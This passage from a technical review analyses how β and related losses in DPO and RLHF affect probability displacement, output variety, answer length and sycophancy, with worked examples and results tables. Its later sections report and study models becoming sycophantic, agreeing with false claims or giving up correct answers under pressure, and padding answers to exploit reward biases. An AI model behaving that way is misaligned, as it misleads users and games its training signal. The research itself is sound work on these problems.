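This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while its chosen responses become much less likely. A single token that the policy now avoids lowers the probability of the whole response, even if the policy would still write most of the rest, so the drop in the chosen log-probability overstates how much the policy's behaviour has changed. Liu, Liu and Cohan had likewise found that a small β let the probabilities of a minority of tokens change far more than those of the others.

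Im and colleagues add a penalty that holds the total probability of the pair near its original value:

λ · [log((π(y_w) + π(y_l)) / (π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l)))]²

If the reference gives each response a probability of 0.40, a policy that gives them 0.70 and 0.10 has learned a strong preference but incurs no penalty, because the total is still 0.80. The penalty discourages the pair from losing total probability to unseen responses, and the DPO loss does not depend on that total at any β. A larger β would have discouraged the strong preference, whereas the penalty does not limit the margin between the two responses.

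N-DPO, a modified loss, replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the probability of a long text is extremely small and sensitive to its length. Training with N-DPO kept the chosen responses about as likely as before. It also moved the probabilities of the outlier tokens much closer to their original values, while changing those of the other tokens little.

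Im and colleagues argue that this happens because a token's contribution to the penalty's gradient is inversely proportional to its probability, so very unlikely tokens dominate. This overstates the effect, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. The derivative is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and almost 1 for a token with probability one in ten million, so the unlikely token receives a push about ten times as strong, rather than millions of times.

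They compared N-DPO with DPO-Positive and the likelihood term in three models trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Each cell shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
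| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |

DPO-Positive preserved the models' general abilities but did not improve their chat performance, and Llama's got worse. The likelihood term did best on the benchmarks for Mistral but very badly on chat for the other two models. Llama fell from 18.8% to 4.1%, whereas Yuan and colleagues obtained a small gain with a weight of 0.03, which suggests that the drop was due more to a poorly chosen weight than to an unavoidable effect of the term. The trained Llama's length-normalised implicit reward ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% after DPO, so the likelihood term had apparently overwhelmed the preference loss.

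N-DPO beat DPO on both measures in all three models. Some of the improvement may come from length normalisation, which N-DPO also applies to the preference loss, but runs without the penalty did worse on AlpacaEval. The penalty helped less consistently when Im and colleagues added it to SimPO. For OLMo, it raised the chat score from 5.2% to 8.7%, but the benchmark average fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 without the penalty.

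Holding the pair's total probability constant also prevents useful displacement. In the earlier example, where displacement was harmless and average quality rose, the pair's total fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The penalty would have opposed that improvement as strongly as it opposes a shift to a harmful response.

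## Calculations and measurements of lost variety

A policy can keep the chosen responses likely and still lose variety. This can happen even when training succeeds, because the optimal policy from which the DPO loss is derived can put nearly all the probability on one response.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The optimum multiplies the odds of A by the exponential of this gap divided by β, so A's odds over B are

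1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1 the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the split in opinion. At β = 0.1 the odds of A are 58 to 1, so the policy gives A 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The table shows A's share for three sizes of majority.

| People who prefer A | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
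|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 51% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 53% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The match at β = 1 depends on the reference splitting its probability evenly. At β = 10 the policy stays close to that even split, so it under-represents the majority.

Slocum and colleagues expect the same mechanism to narrow a model's wording. They argue that even if people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal policy will pick one nearly every time. The table supports this at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1, if 52% of people prefer one word, the optimal policy uses it only 69% of the time.

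Whether amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 60% favour one way of reducing income inequality and 40% another, a policy that recommends the first 98% of the time hides a real disagreement. If the 40% comes from careless labelling, 98% is closer to the truth than 60%. The labels look the same in both cases. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this may be noise, which amplification would usefully remove.

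The calculation also assumes that the data record the split. In datasets with one label per pair, the split appears only as conflicting labels on similar prompts.

### Equally good responses

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies two ways in which the optimum that RLHF and DPO share can lack variety. One is that differences in reward affect probability exponentially. At β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two responses about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the reference model gives both the same probability.

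Responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β, so a rare correct solution gains probability relative to a common one only if its reward is higher. If it is, the two become equally likely when β equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in reference log-probability. In one of the paper's small experiments, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a break-even β of 0.25/1.9, or 0.13, and the trained policies switched from favoring the common response to favoring the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At the optimum, the rare response has 16% of the pair's combined probability when β = 1 and 96% when β = 0.05.

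GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of each good but rare response just enough to satisfy the break-even condition, which makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. This requires numerical rewards, which are available in reinforcement learning but not in DPO.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that β can matter even when all valid answers have the same reward, if the model cannot represent the exact optimum. Suppose a model can learn one of two policies. The first spreads its probability over many answers, 95% of them valid, and has a reverse KL of 0.5 nats from the reference. The second repeats a single answer, is valid 99% of the time and has a reverse KL of 5 nats. With a reward of 1 for a valid answer and a penalty of β times the KL, the varied policy scores 0.90 at β = 0.1 and the repetitive one 0.49. At β = 0.001 the repetitive policy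 scores higher, at 0.985 against 0.9495. If β is small enough, any advantage in validity outweighs the KL penalty. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, and it is unclear how often this situation arises with real models.

### Separate coefficients for entropy and the reference

A reverse KL penalty rewards two things, entropy and agreement with the reference, and β sets the weight of both. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy its own coefficient, α. With H(π) for the entropy of the policy, the objective is

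E_π[r(y)] + α · H(π) + β · E_π[log π_ref(y)]

As in Pipano and colleagues' derivation, r(y) − α log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) must be the same for every response at the optimum. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The entropy coefficient α now determines how strongly rewards sharpen the distribution, and the ratio β/α determines how much the reference counts. When α = β, this is the usual RLHF optimum. Solving for the reward and substituting it into Bradley-Terry, as in DPO, gives the loss

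−log σ(α log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)))

The table shows the probability of A at each optimum, again for the 60% majority but now also with a reference biased against A.

| | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 72% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

Raising β in DPO stops the amplification but makes the policy reproduce the reference model's bias. Raising only α also stops it, but leaves the reference model with little influence on the policy.

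### Comparison with sampling temperature

Developers can already vary a model's output more simply by dividing each token's logit by a temperature t when generating text. Values of t above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and renormalised, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature.

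Raising the token-level temperature soon damages text because a vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.9 and 32,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the unsuitable tokens' combined probability from 10% to 80%. Real distributions are less even, but in Slocum and colleagues' example, a DPO model at t = 1.4 began a story normally and then drifted into strings of code and unrelated names.

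They argue that SPL avoids this because a global temperature preserves the ranking of whole responses, but that cannot be the full explanation. Nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones, so an exact global temperature of 11, the highest they tested, would produce almost nothing but nonsense unless the rewards for nonsense were extremely low. The trained models still wrote mostly sensible text, so they were probably far from the optimum. For any pair and any α, the gradient of the SPL loss raises the odds of the chosen response, and nothing in the loss pushes the policy towards nonsense. If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, a larger α makes the loss flatten sooner. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from training that changes the model less.

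The main comparison used small adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps at β = 0.1, with global temperatures from 1 (ordinary DPO) to 11. The three variety measures were how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, in logical position and in content, across 500 prompts. The three quality measures were a chat benchmark, a separate reward model's scores and the responses' likelihood under the reference model. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature in all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. Filters that exclude very unlikely tokens made high temperatures more usable, and SPL beat all of these filters in only six of the nine pairings. The filters also need no retraining, so they are a serious alternative.

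Variety also helps when a model can try a problem many times. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose extra variety lowers p from 60% to 40% on an easy problem and raises it from 0.5% to 1% on a hard one. With one attempt at each, the model solves fewer problems on average. With 128 attempts, it still almost certainly solves the easy problem, and its chance of solving the hard one rises from 47% to 72%.

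Slocum and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts, SPL did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised token temperature. SPL needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Between 30% and 40% of the 128 solutions repeated earlier ones, which wastes attempts.

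They also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO worsened calibration relative to the fine-tuned starting model, while SPL with a high enough global temperature improved it, with similar accuracy. The amplification calculation predicts this, since a small β turns moderate preferences into near-certainty.

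### Lowering entropy on purpose

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same split for the opposite purpose. Their method, H-DPO, has the same loss as SPL, but they mostly set α below β to make the policy more concentrated. They reason that developers usually sample at temperatures below 1, and that training for a sharp distribution is better than sharpening it afterwards.

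The table gives results for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B trained further on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. It lists the entropy of the responses at temperature 1 and scores on GSM8K, the coding test HumanEval and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| α/β | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 59.6 ± 0.7 |
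| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 60.2 ± 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 60.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 0.6 |

A small reduction in entropy raised every score, although the GSM8K gains are about as large as the variation between seeds. At a ratio of 0.8, the HumanEval score fell below the DPO result.

Lower entropy in training does not always mean less variety in use. The sharper models could be sampled at higher temperatures, and on MMLU-Pro their responses had more entropy than DPO's at the same accuracy. On GSM8K with many attempts, the model with a ratio of 0.8 solved the most problems at temperature 1, while DPO usually did best at 0.5. On HumanEval with more than 100 attempts, the model with a ratio of 1.1 did better than DPO.

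Slocum and colleagues gained from higher entropy on GSM8K only on problems that another model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, so their results don't necessarily contradict those of Omura and colleagues, who scored the whole dataset. Lower entropy suits tasks with one correct answer that the model can usually find, particularly when users see a single response. Higher entropy is better for tasks with many acceptable answers, questions on which people disagree, and hard problems where many attempts can be checked. To choose the ratio, Omura and colleagues suggest training with ordinary DPO and then varying the sampling temperature, which takes little compute. If a lower temperature improves results, a ratio slightly below 1 should help, and if it makes them worse, a ratio above 1 may be better.

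### Maximum entropy at a fixed quality

SPL leaves the developer to find an α that adds variety without lowering quality too much. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, build the condition into the objective. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose expected reward is at least that of the RLHF optimum. The solution is

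π(y) ∝ exp(λ · r(y))

where λ is large enough to meet the quality requirement. The reference has disappeared, so responses with equal rewards become equally likely.

Suppose a prompt has two good responses with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 gives them 0.66, 0.07 and 0.27. QEMPO's solution gives them 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27, which has the same expected reward but makes the two good responses equally likely.

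A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the reverse KL. Its solution is the SPL optimum written with different coefficients, and its loss on preference pairs is the SPL loss. The main experiments used values equivalent to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, which give a global temperature of 1.4. The QEMPO loss on pairs is DPO without a reference, which Liu, Liu and Cohan had already tested on Mistral-7B with worse results than DPO. Pan and colleagues fixed the coefficients of both losses in advance instead of adjusting them until the policy met the quality requirement, so the theory does not guarantee quality in these runs.

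The paper trained four instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. Each cell below shows average diversity, which combines vocabulary, meaning and syntax, followed by the MT-Bench score. The paper labels the baseline RLHF, but it appears to be DPO, since it was trained offline on preference pairs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
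| None | 41.3, 6.00 | 41.3, 5.32 | 37.3, 7.78 | 39.5, 7.67 |
| Baseline, β = 0.01 | 40.4, 6.30 | 41.8, 5.68 | 37.0, 7.90 | 38.0, 7.80 |
| SPL | 42.7, 6.29 | 43.6, 5.15 | 40.8, 7.82 | 37.2, 6.71 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5, 6.43 | 44.1, 5.55 | 38.3, 7.96 | 39.7, 7.31 |
| QEMPO | 42.9, 6.54 | 43.8, 5.82 | 38.7, 7.92 | 39.2, 7.84 |

QEMPO had more diversity than the baseline and a slightly higher quality score in all four models. SPL did very badly on Llama-3.1-8B, with the lowest diversity and quality. Pan and colleagues attribute this to SPL's separate treatment of entropy and the reference. But QEMPO-KL has the same loss as SPL, so the difference between them must come from the coefficients, other training details or chance.

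In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. At first, entropy rose so much that the reward collapsed, because the objective also rewarded variety among wrong answers. They then applied the entropy term only to correct answers. The resulting models did about as well as the RLHF baseline with one attempt and better with many.

### How much variety training actually removes

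The baseline in the table lost little variety. Average diversity fell by at most 1.5 points and rose slightly in one model, although at β = 0.01 the optimum would turn a 60% majority into near-certainty. The gap is large enough to suggest that these policies stopped well short of the optimum, even though diversity scores cannot be converted into probabilities. Learning rates were low, at 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the two larger models.

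Preference training is also only one possible cause of narrow output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO. They also compared how often two answers to the same question coincide in a model and among people. Before fine-tuning on survey data, answers from three of four instruction-tuned models coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of human respondents. After fine-tuning on enough survey answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than human ones, and fine-tuning brought these models closer to the human level too.

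Supervised fine-tuning can do this because its optimum is the distribution of the data. More preference data would not have the same effect because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, it brings a policy closer to an optimum that may itself be concentrated.

### Repeated rounds

Many developers train in rounds. They use the latest policy to write responses for the next set of comparisons, and sometimes also as the next reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses many rounds of IPO, in which a larger coefficient τ means stronger regularization, as a larger β does in DPO.

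Two other settings matter. Let m be the weight of the current policy in the next reference, so that m = 0 keeps the original reference and m = 1 replaces it completely. Let s be the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source. Each round then produces

π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^m · π_ref(y)^(1−m) · exp(g(y)/τ)

where g(y) is the rate at which y beats the responses sampled in that round.

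If all the responses come from a fixed source (s = 0), g never changes. Setting π_next equal to π shows that the policy settles at the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of τ(1 − m). For example, τ = 1 and m = 0.9 lead to the same final policy as one round with τ = 0.1. With m = 1, each round applies the same advantages again, so the policy never settles unless all the responses have equal win rates.

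Sampling from the current policy adds a second feedback loop. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and both beat C 99% of the time. The gap between A's and B's win rates is 0.1 times the share of samples that are A or B, because both do equally well against C. With τ = 0.01 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, one round of training gives A 73% of their combined probability if C makes up 90% of the samples, but 99.99% if C makes up 10%. A's lead over B therefore grows as training removes C from the policy's output.

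The long-run result depends on the preferences. In one case the paper considers, the responses have a clear ranking, and the higher-ranked response's win rate never falls as the gap between two responses widens. If m = 1, entropy falls in every round after some point, and the top response ends up with all the probability. If m is below 1, the other responses keep some probability, but their share approaches zero as s/(τ(1 − m)) grows.

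Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table applies the paper's conditions to such a cycle with 70% win rates, a uniform reference and a start near an even split.

| m | s | Oscillates if τ is below | Sure to converge if τ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.73 |
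| 1 | 1 | any value | none |

A τ of 0.2 is safe with a fixed reference but leads to oscillation when m = 0.9. Anchoring the reference to the original model, mixing in responses from a fixed source and raising τ all make training more stable. However, convergence does not guarantee variety, because a policy can converge to a single response.

The paper tested these results in simulations with win rates derived from the ratings in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset. Each simulation tracked the probabilities of four responses over 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. Raising m or s/τ made oscillations larger on average and reduced the final entropy. Of the simulated cases, 118 had cyclic preferences and 4,924 had a clear ranking, so loss of variety is probably the more common danger. A parallel analysis of DPO reached the same qualitative conclusions.

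## Experiments on which behaviours training reinforces

At the RLHF optimum, lowering β enlarges every effect of the reward, including unwanted ones such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the judges' choices imply a reward 0.5 higher for agreeing than for correcting the user. The optimal model then agrees 21% of the time at β = 10, 29% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1. The same amplification turns a majority view into near-unanimity. If the judges favour correction by 0.5 instead, the figures are 19%, 13% and 0.2%. β therefore changes only the size of the shift, whose direction here depends on the preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of shift, but its β is the inverse of the one used here.

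The direction can also depend on β if responses of the same kind differ in reward. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers correct the user and have a reward of 1, 15% agree clumsily and have a reward of −1, and 5% agree in a polished way and have a reward of 2.

| | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 20% | 18% | 16% | 64% | 99.9% |

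Mild optimization mostly removes the clumsy agreement, and stronger optimization replaces the corrections with polished agreement. A developer who tested only β = 10 and β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Most experiments on such behaviours hold β fixed, so they don't test whether real training behaves like this. The main exceptions are experiments on length, which vary β.

### Longer answers and a penalty on length

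Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers among the three tested (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05).

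Their remedy subtracts α times a response's length from its reward. The derivation of the DPO loss then goes through as before and gives

−log σ(βΔ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO needs a margin of 10 to predict a 73% preference. With α = 0.05, a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer needs no margin at all for that prediction, because the length term already accounts for it. If the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter, the margin has to reach 20. Training therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer response won and more from pairs in which the shorter one did.

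The effect of the per-token penalty α depends on β, because the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β) for every token. At α = 0.01, fifty extra tokens divide the probability by about 150 if β is 0.1, but by only 2.7 if β is 0.5.

The length penalty and a larger β both kept answers short, but the larger β also held back useful changes. Weakly regularized runs with the length penalty produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, yet they had a higher KL, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to favour long ones, but that bias can't explain a difference between answers of similar length.

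On HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with less than 40% of the KL and almost half the length. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

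Biased labels may not explain all of the extra length. Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss itself depends on length, because it sums log-ratios over tokens and a longer response contributes more terms. Their down-sampling remedy leaves β unchanged, as does a later method from *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, which changes both the data and the loss so that the model learns length requirements separately from other preferences.

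### How tightly constrained runs use their deviation

In their summarization sweep, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by answer length. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and regressed each answer's log-ratio on its number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every model size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small.

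This result counts against the view that a stronger penalty is always safer. If β scaled down everything the policy learned equally, length would explain the same share of the log-ratios in tight and loose runs, but it explained a larger share in the tight ones. The finding is compatible with the shorter answers that Park and colleagues saw at large β, because length could explain 40% of a small shift and 20% of a much larger one, and the larger shift would still add more words. A large β limits the total damage from a crude feature such as length, but such features may account for most of the change that remains.

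Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a policy with limited capacity, due to either its small size or a tight KL budget, extrapolates from simpler features. The correlation doesn't establish this. Low-KL points can come from early checkpoints as well as from a large β, and Park and colleagues' runs show that length is learned early, so the stage of training could produce the same pattern. Longer summaries may also cover more of the original post, in which case some of the correlation reflects quality. To isolate the effect of the KL budget, an experiment would have to compare runs at the same stage of training and with the same answer length.

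Part of the correlation is also arithmetic. When a policy generates an answer, the expected log-ratio of each token is the KL at that position, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have larger total log-ratios even if the policy is not biased towards length. This may be one reason Park and colleagues found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers but little of it on the training data.

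The arithmetic does not easily explain the trend with KL, though. If tokens' log-ratios vary independently with a small mean k, each has a variance of about 2k. For answers averaging 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 15, length would explain about 5% of the variance in the summed log-ratio at k = 0.02 and 36% at k = 0.2. Length's share would grow with the KL, the opposite of what the regressions found. Length could still contribute to the gap between model sizes, since the smallest model reached the highest KL.

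Even with the length penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model got better and then worse as the KL grew, so length was not the only problem. The penalized model did better than ordinary DPO after correction for length, but worse at low KL.

### Sycophancy and responses that don't end

Training can remove one bad behaviour and introduce another. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language models that play the therapist in exercises for autistic children. When a child answers wrongly or changes the subject, clinical practice is to repeat or simplify the instruction without giving praise. Sycophantic models instead affirm the mistake or follow the child to the new subject.

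The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on clinical dialogues, then trained them on 912 preference pairs. GPT-4.1 made each pair by rewriting one response with as few changes as possible, but the two versions still differed in more than half their text on average. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test dialogues, which GPT-4.1 judged for sycophancy.

| Training | Not sycophantic | Average tokens | Answers of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences |
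|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.2% | 9.5 | 4 of 182 | 1.0% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 19 of 182 | 4.1% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 2 of 182 | 0.4% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 1 of 182 | 0.3% |

DPO greatly reduced sycophancy, but some of the trained model's answers were repetitive and went on too long. To find out why, Lai and colleagues gave each model a reference response up to its last word and measured the probability of the token that ends a response. That probability was much lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. Liu, Liu and Cohan had found that the same token became less likely at small values of β.

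The training data offer a simple explanation that the paper doesn't test. Chosen responses averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8, so the loss often penalised stopping early. In the test set, chosen and rejected responses were almost equal in length.

TD-DPO changes how strongly the loss penalises each token of the rejected response. It worked best when tokens that differ from the chosen response counted double and tokens that both responses share counted half. Giving shared tokens almost no weight worked less well. Compared with the fine-tuned model, DPO and TD-DPO changed the probabilities of the differing tokens by nearly the same amount, but DPO changed the probabilities of the shared tokens more.

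If about 37% of the tokens in a rejected response are shared, as the average similarity of the pairs suggests, the average weight in TD-DPO is about 1.4. Its advantage would then come from which tokens it pushes down, not from a weaker push overall, which is how the equal-weight control prevented collapse in the OLMo experiment. But SimPO also avoided long, repetitive answers without weighting tokens, so drift on shared tokens may not be the whole cause. The study compared losses and ways of building pairs but not values of β, so it can't show whether a larger β would have kept the end token likely.

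### Capability loss with steady chosen responses

A likelihood term can keep the likelihood of the chosen responses steady while the model loses another ability. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained small add-ons to Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, in eight runs of 180 steps with different random seeds. The loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens and included a likelihood term of weight 0.5, with β fixed at 0.5.

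In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. The other 171 pairs trained the model to call the right software tool. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks of 160 questions, each requiring a short answer in an exact format.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log-probability of correct answers, per token |
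|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Yuan decided in advance to treat a task as preserved only if the data ruled out a change of more than 5 points. Extraction met this standard, tool calls narrowly missed it, and sorting missed it in every run. The chosen responses in the training data were about as likely after training as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected responses becoming less likely.

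The likelihood term therefore protected the responses it was applied to, but not correct answers to other kinds of prompt. Sorting requires a single label, the format least like the long analyses that training rewarded. Neither sorting nor extraction appeared in the preference pairs, but the model could still do extraction, perhaps because it used many of the same companies and sections as the pairs. Three tasks are too few to tell whether similarity in format or in source material matters.

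Sorting accuracy had already fallen to 85.2% after 20 steps, averaged 58.7% midway through training and then recovered slightly, so the damage did not simply grow with the margin. At the midpoint, almost a fifth of the answers were invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Later in training, the model invented fewer labels but more often chose the wrong valid one. Yuan used a constant learning rate without warmup, so the initial drop in accuracy may come from large early updates.

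The study has no run without the likelihood term, and Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to any one part of the loss. A run with only the likelihood term would also help, since imitating long analyses could by itself make a model worse at giving one-word labels. Because β was fixed, the experiment can't show whether stronger regularization would have preserved sorting. It does show that the stability of chosen responses doesn't reliably indicate what else has changed.

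### Sycophancy from ordinary preference data

Two studies followed sycophancy through the training stages of open models and came to different conclusions about preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was present after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, challenged each answer and counted how often the model abandoned it. By this measure, sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during the DPO stage.

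Both studies tested OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, and their results are more similar than their conclusions. The table shows sycophancy before and after the DPO stage.

| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: challenge without another answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues: challenge naming a wrong answer | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: rebuttals of correct answers | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
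| Yang and colleagues: agreement with opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Yang and colleagues: flattering personal advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Both studies found that, after DPO, OLMo 3 gave in to factual rebuttals more often and Tülu 3 less often. The size of OLMo 3's increase depends on how much pressure the test applies. When the user names a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gives in almost every time even before DPO, which leaves little room for an increase. The small average change that Yang and colleagues report may be partly due to tests on which the models already scored high before DPO.

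Blank and colleagues traced the rise in OLMo 3 to the models that wrote the preference data. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Training only on these pairs raised OLMo 3's rate to 38.1%, and training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. The model trained on reversed labels still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so it was not generally resistant to pressure. It also did much worse on factual questions.

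Almost none of the pairs showed a user disputing an answer, and chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it. The proposed explanation is that training on pairs built this way rewards whatever distinguishes one writer from the other, so the implicit reward approximates the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities. Across 15 pairings of models, the log-ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

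Changing the loss did not prevent the transfer. Six alternatives to DPO, including the reference-free SimPO and ORPO, raised sycophancy to between 32% and 45%. Supervised fine-tuning on just the chosen responses raised it less, to 21%. All the ordinary DPO runs used β = 5, the value in OLMo 3's recipe. If the explanation is right, β affects how far the policy moves towards the chosen writer's habits, and the choice of writers determines which habits those are.

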